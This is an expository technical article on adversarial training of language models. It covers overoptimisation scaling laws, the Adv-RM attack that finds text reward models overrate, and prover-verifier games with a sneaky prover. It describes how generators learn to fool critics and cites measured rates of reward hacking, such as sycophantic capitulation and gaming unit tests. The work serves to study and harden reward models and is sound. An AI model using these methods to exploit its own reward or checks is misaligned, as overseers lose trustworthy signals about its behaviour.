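# Training a language model to stray off-distribution while another model critiques it

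## Generators, critics and what "off-distribution" means

Adversarial training of language models uses two models with opposed rewards. The generator writes text, and the critic judges it with a score, a label or a written objection. Training rewards the generator for text that the critic misjudges, then corrects the critic on those cases, and usually repeats this for a few rounds. Developers mostly do this to improve the critic, which can then filter answers, flag false statements and supply the reward for training other models. A few designs aim to improve the generator instead.

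*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. A generator model receives a question and a few passages of text, with instructions to write a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or goes beyond them. One sample question asks when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. That chemist, William Crookes, died in 1919, but the sample fabrication gives 1905. A second model, the detector, judges each fabricated answer ten times. The generator's reward rises with the number of times the detector misses the falsehood, but falls to zero if the detector misses it all ten times. The detector then trains on the fabrications. Both models start as copies of the same model, which has 4 to 8 billion parameters depending on the experiment.

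### Three senses of the word

Researchers call the text that such a generator produces off-distribution, or out-of-distribution. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible text. A text is off-distribution only relative to a particular distribution, so the term means little without a named reference distribution.

Text can count as off-distribution if the generator would hardly ever have written it before the adversarial training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a common example, in which models trained too long against an automatic score start giving very long answers where short ones would be better.

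"Off-distribution" can also mean unlike the examples from which the critic learned to judge. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) found that leading critics of up to 340 billion parameters gave high scores to answers without any punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Professional raters rarely see such answers, so their ratings contain little that would teach a critic to mark them down.

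The thallium answer need not be odd in either of these ways, but it is unsupported, meaning that it makes a claim that contradicts the source document or can't be verified from it. Whether a claim is supported depends on the contents of the document, not on the claim's style, frequency or truth. If the passages never mention Crookes's death, then the correct year, 1919, is as unsupported as 1905.

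In practice, text can have one of these properties without the other. "Who died in 1905" is ordinary English, of a kind common in both models' training data, and is wrong only in light of the document. The opposite case is a correct answer in an odd form. Reference answers in question datasets are often a single name or number, and a bare "1919" can be fully supported by the passages while looking like nothing a chat model writes. Yang and colleagues therefore kept these reference answers out of the detector's training, because a detector trained on them as examples of good answers could have scored well by checking length.

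Text can also be unusual for the generator but typical of the critic's training data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to imitate GPT-5 Chat, using a critic that learns to rank about 192,000 GPT-5 Chat answers above the small model's. When a small model begins to write like GPT-5 Chat, its answers differ from its usual output but resemble many that the critic was trained on.

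Measuring how far text is off-distribution requires an explicit reference. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless examples from three public collections. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the filter flags text that lies far from the examples. The paper doesn't use the more obvious test, low probability under a language model, because earlier work showed that models sometimes assign high probability to very strange inputs. The filter assumes that dangerous text looks atypical, which may be true of many attacks on chatbots but probably isn't true of a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

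### How the models train, and how researchers score them

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in those responses. This method needs examples, and nobody has a collection of falsehoods that the current critic will miss, so the generator has to find them through reinforcement learning. It writes its own responses, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

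The score often comes from a reward model, a critic that learns from pairs of responses which of the two people (or another model) preferred. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Nothing in the formula ties scores to a common scale, so a 4 from one reward model and a 4 from another mean different things. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, treats the score as a proxy at best for what people want.

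Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It applies the same loss to the same pairs but replaces $r$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The log-ratio measures how much more probable a response is under the model in training, $\pi$, than under a frozen earlier copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to that copy.

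Many recent systems, those of Yang and Ma included, use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, eight in both of these cases, and the algorithm compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages $A_i$ are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update therefore makes the 0.9 response more probable and the 0.1 response less probable. If the critic gives every response the same score, all the advantages are zero, and the group affects the update only through any penalty term.

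Left unchecked, this process can move a model far from readable prose, so most recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the new model writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A response that has a probability of 0.20 under the new model and 0.01 under the old one enters that average as $\log 20$, or about 3. The penalty is large when the model often writes things it used to write rarely, so it measures how unusual the text has become for the generator, not how unfamiliar it is to the critic.

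Critics that label text can also be scored, using precision, the share of flagged answers that deserved a flag, and recall, the share of bad answers that the critic flagged. A critic that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so researchers combine the two in F1, the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer to the lower of the two scores. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on answers in which people had marked the unsupported claims. On question answering, without written reasoning, it had a recall of 88.1%, a precision of 32.6% and an F1 of 47.6%, so it caught nearly nine in ten bad answers, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Precision also depends on how common bad answers are in the test, which makes F1 hard to compare across datasets.

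### Why push a model off-distribution on purpose

A critic that has stopped learning is reliable only near the text it learned from, and a generator trained against it moves away from that text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score "gold". They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used the labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest.

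The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy went on reporting improvement. This is overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it decays (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). Under best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the net gain is zero. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still fitted up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance.

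Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to text that has become unfamiliar to the proxy. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the generator keeps lengthening its answers past the point where that is true. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking responses with a high proxy score would select partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The gold score would then lag behind the proxy but keep rising. The "human" in the study was itself a model, so the experiment does not cover errors in human judgement.

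Later work has found the pattern to be general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The predicted dependence on $M$ closely matched experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as those experiments did, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4.

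A KL penalty, which looks like the natural remedy, did little in the 2022 experiments. It made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would have, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might change this. The result fits the distinction drawn above, since the penalty keeps the generator near its own original distribution, while the problem arises when outputs leave the critic's training distribution. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

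Adversarial training changes the critic instead. Developers can train a generator to find text that the critic overrates, before a generator drifts into such text during ordinary training, and retrain the critic on what it finds. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that $k$ rounds of plain retraining on fresh data, over the same total distance, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round, but did not check this. The slow growth in Aouad's paper applies to comparisons chosen without knowing where the critic errs. Adversarial training chooses comparisons to expose those errors, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection for future work.

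### The min-max game, and what changes for text

The practice of training a judge on its opponent's output became widespread through image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ that estimates the probability that an image $x$ is real. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Both work on one quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ tries to lower:

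$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, the share of real images among all images that look like $x$. Substituting this into the formula shows that the generator does best when its images have the same distribution as the data, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

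The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Neural networks meet neither condition, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees do not hold for them. In practice, training alternates between the two models. Too many generator updates in a row can make the generator produce the same few images over and over.

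At the equilibrium in the 2014 theory of generative adversarial networks, the generator produces good images and the discriminator can only guess. That would be a failure for a generator meant to write bad text, and anyone who wants a detector of false claims needs the critic to keep winning often enough to be useful. The theory therefore gives these designs their alternating training but doesn't guarantee where that training will end.

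Text adds a further difficulty because words are discrete. The pixel values in an image can change by tiny amounts, so the discriminator can pass back a gradient that specifies how to change each pixel to make the image more convincing. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, observed that a slight change to a word makes little sense, because the vocabulary probably has no word at the new position. They instead used the discriminator's score for the finished text as a reward. To credit single words, they had the generator complete each unfinished sentence several times and averaged the scores. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and Ma and colleagues also use the critic's score as a reward, with far larger models. However, a reward ranks only the texts that the generator happened to write and gives no information about others, so a kind of error that never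 appears in the samples is never rewarded.

Training the generator and critic in turns can also make the critic forget earlier kinds of errors. Ma and colleagues describe a generator that shifts from false answers to unhelpful refusals. A critic trained only on the latest output then gets no more practice on false answers, though the generator may well return to them. They filled half of each training batch with older examples. With this change, the critic's accuracy on new output fell below chance once during a training run, compared with six times without it, and the resulting models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher in head-to-head judgements.

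### Making sure that the text is bad

The generator's task is to write bad text that the critic accepts. The critic has not failed if it accepts a good answer, and a generator that earns reward by writing good answers is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a shortcut that does not do what the designers wanted. Every design therefore needs some reason to believe that the text is bad, and that reason largely determines how the design pushes the generator.

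One way is to tell the generator to be wrong, as in the thallium case. The generator may still write something true, so designers add a validator, a check outside both models such as a known answer or a program they can run. Another way is to alter a correct text. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator changes a correct reasoning step so that it is wrong but still passes as correct. The edited step can be compared with the original, though the edit may leave the step correct.

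Many requests have neither a known answer nor a correct original. A request for advice on a difficult letter, for example, has many acceptable replies. For such cases, Bukharin and colleagues reward the generator most when its critics disagree, with one reward model rating a response highly and another rating it very low. A wide gap means that at least one of the two is wrong. It is weaker evidence about which one, and there is no gap when both make the same mistake.

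## Searching for text that a reward model overrates

Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech published in April 2025, rewards a generator for responses on which two reward models disagree. These responses then serve as bad examples in the training data for a new version of the reward model under attack. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 searching for samples on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but they did not build such a system, and it would have needed a great deal of annotators' time. Adv-RM replaces the annotators with a second reward model.

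### What disagreement measures

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided the main evidence that disagreement between reward models is informative. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. Then they fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on fresh examples from the same source. At 3 billion parameters, for instance, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they diverged on text that optimisation had selected. When each model picked the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time, and reinforcement learning against one of the models reduced the agreement further.

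Preference data plausibly determine a reward model's scores only for text that resembles the data, and leave its other scores to chance. If so, a large gap between two reward models' scores for a response suggests that the response lies outside their training distribution. Bukharin and colleagues also assume that such a response is probably poor, because it differs so much from the expert responses in the data. That will usually be right, though an excellent answer in an unusual form would be an exception.

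Some algebra shows how much this step assumes. Suppose that each score is the sum of the response's true quality $q$, an error $c$ that both models share, and an error $u$ of the model's own, much as in the analysis by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The difference between the two scores is then

$$R_1 - R_2 = (q + c + u_1) - (q + c + u_2) = u_1 - u_2.$$

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels both the text's quality and the error they share. The gap can therefore indicate quality only if the models' separate errors happen to be larger on poor text.

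Bukharin and colleagues tested the premise with a gold reward model like that of Gao and colleagues, but with 70 billion parameters. They used it to label a set of preference pairs, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those pairs, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on responses from the adversarial generator. The reward model under attack gave both sets of responses similar scores, so the difference can't be explained by that model giving the adversarial responses lower scores.

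The −0.70 is less surprising given that the generator had been trained to get low scores from the second reward model. That model had learned from the gold model's labels, so a very low score from it tends to go with a low score from the gold model. Still, the result supports Adv-RM's choice to look only at extreme cases of disagreement.

Disagreement among reward models is more commonly used as a penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed subtracting a multiple of the variance among several reward models' scores from their average during training, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) still describes this sort of pessimism as the natural remedy for an imperfect reward model. But if disagreement is almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses, the penalty mostly adds noise until the generator has drifted a long way. Disagreement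 also failed to help in a 2022 study recounted by Afrin and Shihab, where Gleave and Irving used it to choose which examples people should label next and did no better than choosing at random.

### The generator's reward

The generator in Adv-RM starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the second one, with both sets of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest objective would reward any large gap between them, provided that $R_1$ scores the response above a threshold $T(x)$, the average that it gives to the starting model's own responses to the prompt $x$. But a generator could meet that objective with good responses that $R_2$ rates highly and $R_1$ rates even more highly. The reward is therefore

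$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is meant to make failed attacks score below successful ones. It was 25 in the experiments. The appendix gives −25, presumably a sign error, since subtracting −25 would reward failure. Because $R_1$ also appears in the second line, a failed response earns more the closer it comes to the threshold, so the generator can learn from failed attempts.

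The table works through three invented responses, with $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ rates it well, $R_2$ badly | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Both rate it well | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Both rate it badly | −3 | −4 | 1 | 37 | −28 |

The first two responses have the same gap of 3, so with $\lambda = 1$ the generator would have no reason to prefer the first. In the terms used above, the weighted difference is

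$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the first term vanishes. Above 1, the generator's reward rises as the quality $q$ falls, which is why the second model is weighted more heavily. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12. With weights that large, $R_1$ hardly matters once a response has cleared the threshold, because lowering $R_2$ by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the reward as much as raising $R_1$ by a whole one. In effect, the generator looks for the text that $R_2$ rates lowest among text that $R_1$ still rates above average. Without the threshold, as the third row shows, nonsense that both models rate badly would get the highest reward.

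They tested these choices by removing them one at a time. In this test, an attack counted as a success only if $R_1$ scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of the training prompts. The success rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights for the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

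### From attacks to a new reward model

The generator is trained with RLOO, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. It writes four responses to each prompt, and RLOO compares the reward of each with the average of the other three. Adv-RM collects responses from the whole training run and keeps those that score above the threshold on $R_1$ and whose weighted difference has a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If those differences followed a normal curve, about one in 40 of the starting model's responses would meet the z-score requirement. "Off-distribution" here means unusual for the starting model, as measured by the two reward models' scores. When $\lambda$ is 10, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of roughly 10 among the starting model's responses, so the first response in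 the table has a z-score of about 2.1 and just passes. Without the filter, the success rate was 73.3% instead of 92.9%.

Each response that passes becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one from the starting model to the same prompt, which $R_1$ scores above the average for that prompt but below the adversarial response. Every new pair therefore reverses the current reward model's ranking. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, with the usual pairwise loss. They then attacked the new model, added the resulting pairs and trained from scratch again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

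The method needs no human labels for these pairs, but it depends on $R_2$ to judge them correctly. The term $-\lambda u_2$ also lets the generator earn reward with a decent response that $R_2$ underrates, and retraining would then teach $R_1$ to make the same mistake. The paper doesn't report how often this happened in the training pairs, though its human evaluation of attacks on larger reward models gives some idea.

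### How often the attacks succeeded

That evaluation covered three reward models that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They have 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. $R_2$ was Llama-Nemotron 70B for the attacks on the other two models and an unnamed in-house model for the attack on Llama-Nemotron. An attack succeeded when the reward model under attack preferred one response in a pair and the judge preferred the other. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which response, judged about 50 pairs per method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts.

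| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness, and attacks on one seldom worked on another. The overrated text included repetitions of the prompt, as well as the unpunctuated answers and random insertions already mentioned. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a generator against each reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results. By human judgement, only 18% to 24% of these generators' responses were successful attacks. In the experiments with the gold model, such overtrained generators often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds much worse text than ordinary overoptimisation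 does in its early stages, and it was not obvious in advance that training on Adv-RM's text would protect against ordinary overoptimisation.

If the human figures also hold for the training pairs, up to about a fifth of those pairs could be mislabeled or contain two responses of similar quality. The true share may be lower because the filter removes weak cases.

Humans judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B successful, while Llama 405B judged 24% successful. The standard errors are about 5 and 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The scoring rule may explain some of it. Each model judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the attack counted as a failure, just as if the judge had preferred the bad response. Results for TextFooler suggest that this matters. TextFooler is an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, so its pairs are nearly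 identical. Llama 405B judged 1% to 2% of its attacks successful, while humans judged 13% to 20% successful and DeepSeek-R1 27% to 56%.

But the same rule applied to the other two reward models, where Llama 405B came within a few points of the humans. Llama 405B may have overrated the same text as Llama-Nemotron 70B, which is also built on a Llama model. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may mislead model judges as well as reward models, and that these judges may therefore understate the success rate. They do not separate the inconsistent verdicts from the wrong ones, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A developer relying on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that Llama-Nemotron 70B resisted three attacks in four.

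### What the retraining achieved

To measure the benefit, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public set of human preferences, with and without the adversarial pairs, and used each to train a generator of the same size. With the ordinary reward model, the generator improved at first and then got worse. With the Adv-RM version, it kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps, as judged by Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron 70B on 128 held-out prompts. A simpler method called RRM, which adds responses borrowed from other prompts to the training data, also did well, but its training was less stable.

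In the experiments with the gold model, Adv-RM only slightly raised the peak score, which is the score a developer would get by stopping training at the right moment. Most of the gain came from avoiding the later decline. That is still useful, because a developer without a gold model doesn't know when the score has peaked.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed. The overall RewardBench score rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Scores improved on difficult chat questions (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7) but fell slightly on easier chat and safety. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, and RewardBench was also used to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so the 0.7-point gain shows little more than that accuracy was not seriously harmed.

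Results were best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A generator that has found one weakness tends to keep producing the same sort of text, and a reward model trained on thousands of near-copies may overfit to them. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by training several generators with different second reward models and pooling the generators' outputs.

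The method also takes three times as much computing. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 data-centre chips, while conventional training took 224, of which 32 were for the reward model and 192 for the generator. Each round of Adv-RM adds 224 hours, for a full training run of the adversarial generator and another of the new reward model, so most of the extra time goes to the search. The total appears to leave out training $R_2$.

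### Other grounds for calling the text bad

Later methods mostly still search for overrated text, but they use different evidence that the text is bad. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use no second reward model. They train a generator on preference data with the labels reversed, so it tends to write the kind of response people rejected. As it writes, the reward model under attack scores the most probable next words, and the method picks those that score well while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a bad response with a high score. The same procedure also finds good responses that the reward model underrates, an error Adv-RM doesn't look for, when the generator is trained normally and the method picks words that score low.

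They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. They then added the failures to the data, which enlarged the dataset by about a tenth, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one safety dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. The published version by Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reports an average gain in robustness of 35% to 45% against four kinds of altered text, such as padded or misspelt responses, for reward models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The evidence that a response is bad now comes from the generator's training. This evidence is no more certain than a second reward model's score, but it doesn't depend on two reward models making different mistakes.

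Reward models also still overrate some text far outside normal language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used search to find gibberish that a reward model at the top of a newer version of RewardBench scored above answers from GPT-5. The same model gave random gibberish low scores, so a test on random samples would have missed the problem. Failures also persist on more readable text. *HARVE* (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a matching one that exploits a known weakness, and found severe failures on some categories across eight reward models.

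We can therefore conclude little about other attacks from the fact that Adv-RM's own attack stopped working after two rounds. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks. In their own experiments, which covered search engines' ranking models as well as reward models, training against swapped words often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. Combining several kinds of adversarial training worked best. Even then, an attack that swapped in plausible words succeeded on 97% of the responses tested against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, down from 99%, though the average number of edits it needed rose from 49 to 83. Few generators in training would search that hard. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained with the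 adversarially trained reward model won about 46% of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary version and lost 39% to 43%, a small but statistically significant lead.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of Adv-RM by another group. They used Adv-RM as a baseline for their own method on three familiar kinds of reward hacking. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers under pressure from the user 67.6% of the time. Adv-RM reduced this to 47.6%, and their method to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% measured before reinforcement learning. On programming tasks, 56.9% of solutions gamed the tests with ordinary training, 36.4% with Adv-RM and 18.4% with their method. Adv-RM preserved helpfulness and coding ability better than any of the other baselines.

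Beigi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same training data, so disagreement between the models can't reveal them. This explanation is plausible, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) offers some support for it. Two 7-billion-parameter judges that differed only in their training seed had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. However, Beigi and colleagues did not test the explanation by rerunning Adv-RM with a less closely related second model.

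The method trains a generator to exploit a fixed reward model while a small classifier learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During later training, the classifier reduces the reward of any response it flags as suspicious. To separate the effect of better examples from the effect of this defence, one experiment used the same generator's output only to retrain the reward model, much as Adv-RM does. The rate of giving in to the user was then 43.1%, and the rate of gaming tests was 32.3%. On both measures, better examples account for less than half of the improvement over Adv-RM, and the rest came from checking each response while the generator was still learning.

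## Training one model to argue convincingly for wrong answers

Adv-RM needs a second reward model because nobody has marked the generator's responses as good or bad. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can mark solutions by checking their final answers against it. Developers can then reward a generator directly for wrong solutions that a critic accepts as correct. This kind of training is called a prover-verifier game, with the generator as the "prover" and the critic, usually the weaker model, as the "verifier". The game produces a more reliable critic, but its designers mostly hope for a generator whose correct solutions a weaker model or a hurried person can check.

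*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The generator sends the critic a message about the question, and the critic answers. Training rewards the critic for answering correctly, and rewards the generator when the critic answers "yes", whatever the true answer. The two rewards agree when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the generator gains only by misleading the critic. To do well against such a generator, the critic has to rely on messages that it can check for itself.

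### Why the critic should commit first

Whether the game produces such a critic depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues show this with a small example where the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no and the critic sees only the generator's message. The generator can follow an informative policy, sending "1" when the answer is yes and "0" when it is no, or it can send "2" every time. It can't send "1" when the answer is no, just as nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement. The generator's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the critic assigns to "yes".

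Suppose the generator commits to a policy first. If it picks the informative policy, the critic infers the correct answer from the message and gives "yes" a probability of zero in half the cases, so the generator's loss is infinite. If it always sends "2", the critic can do no better than give "yes" a probability of one half, and the generator's loss is 1. The generator therefore minimizes its loss by always sending "2", which gives the critic no useful information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of burying the truth in noise.

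Now suppose the critic commits first, to the rule of accepting only "1". Vagueness no longer earns the generator anything, and its best reply is to send "1" whenever it can, which is whenever the answer is yes. This is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, a leader fixes its strategy, a follower makes its best reply, and the leader chooses in the knowledge of what that reply will be. With $\mathcal{L}_v$ and $\mathcal{L}_p$ for the losses of the critic $v$ and the generator $p$,

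$$v^* = \arg\min_v \mathcal{L}_v\big(v, p^*(v)\big), \qquad p^*(v) = \arg\min_p \mathcal{L}_p(v, p).$$

It also matters when the critic sees the question. A critic that sees it before choosing a rule can adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right this time, and learn nothing about checking. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders and found only two in which reaching an equilibrium is equivalent to reliable checking. In both, the critic commits to its rule before it sees the question and before the generator moves. When the two models choose simultaneously, reliable checking is still an equilibrium, but so is a critic that ignores the generator.

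Their experiments used small networks and alternating updates, which only approximate a game with a leader. In one task, a 10-by-10 image contains a red or a blue plus sign. The critic can look at only part of the image, and the generator, which always argues for blue, tells it where to look. High accuracy during training would prove little, because the critic might have learned to spot some habit of the generator's that gives the answer away. The researchers froze the critic and attacked it, first by training the generator further and then by optimising the messages directly. The critic's precision was 1.0 under the first attack and 0.99 under the second. A critic trained with a fully cooperative generator had a precision of zero under both. These are the best results from four training runs, on a problem where a person can easily see how to check the answer.

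### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the prover-verifier game to large language models at OpenAI. The generator writes a solution $z$ to a mathematics problem $x$, and the critic gives it a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A generator $\pi$ is checkable by the critic if two conditions hold.

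- **Completeness:** on every problem, the generator's solution is correct and the critic accepts it, so $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** no generator $\pi'$ from the same family of models can get a wrong solution accepted. Whenever $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$, the score $v(x,\pi'(x))$ is 0 as well.

Neither people nor language models meet these conditions perfectly, so in the experiments Kirchner and colleagues settle for a generator that is usually right and a critic that withstands a limited set of attacks.

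One generator plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover $h$ it should write correct solutions, and as the sneaky prover $s$ it should write wrong ones. In both roles it should convince the critic. The rewards of the critic and the generator are

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,l(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))) + l(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\,\big],$$

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))) + r(v(x,s(x)),\,1 - c(x,s(x)))\,\big].$$

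The loss $l$ is zero only if the critic's score equals the truth. The second argument of $r$ is 1 if the solution suits the role. Any solution that suits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one must get a higher reward.

The theorem assumes that the family of generators contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions and that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution. Under these assumptions, a critic and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. This is because if the critic gave any wrong solution a score above zero, a sneaky prover able to write anything would write that solution, and the critic would incur a loss that a stricter rule would have avoided. A helpful prover with a wrong solution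 could always get a higher reward by switching to a correct one.

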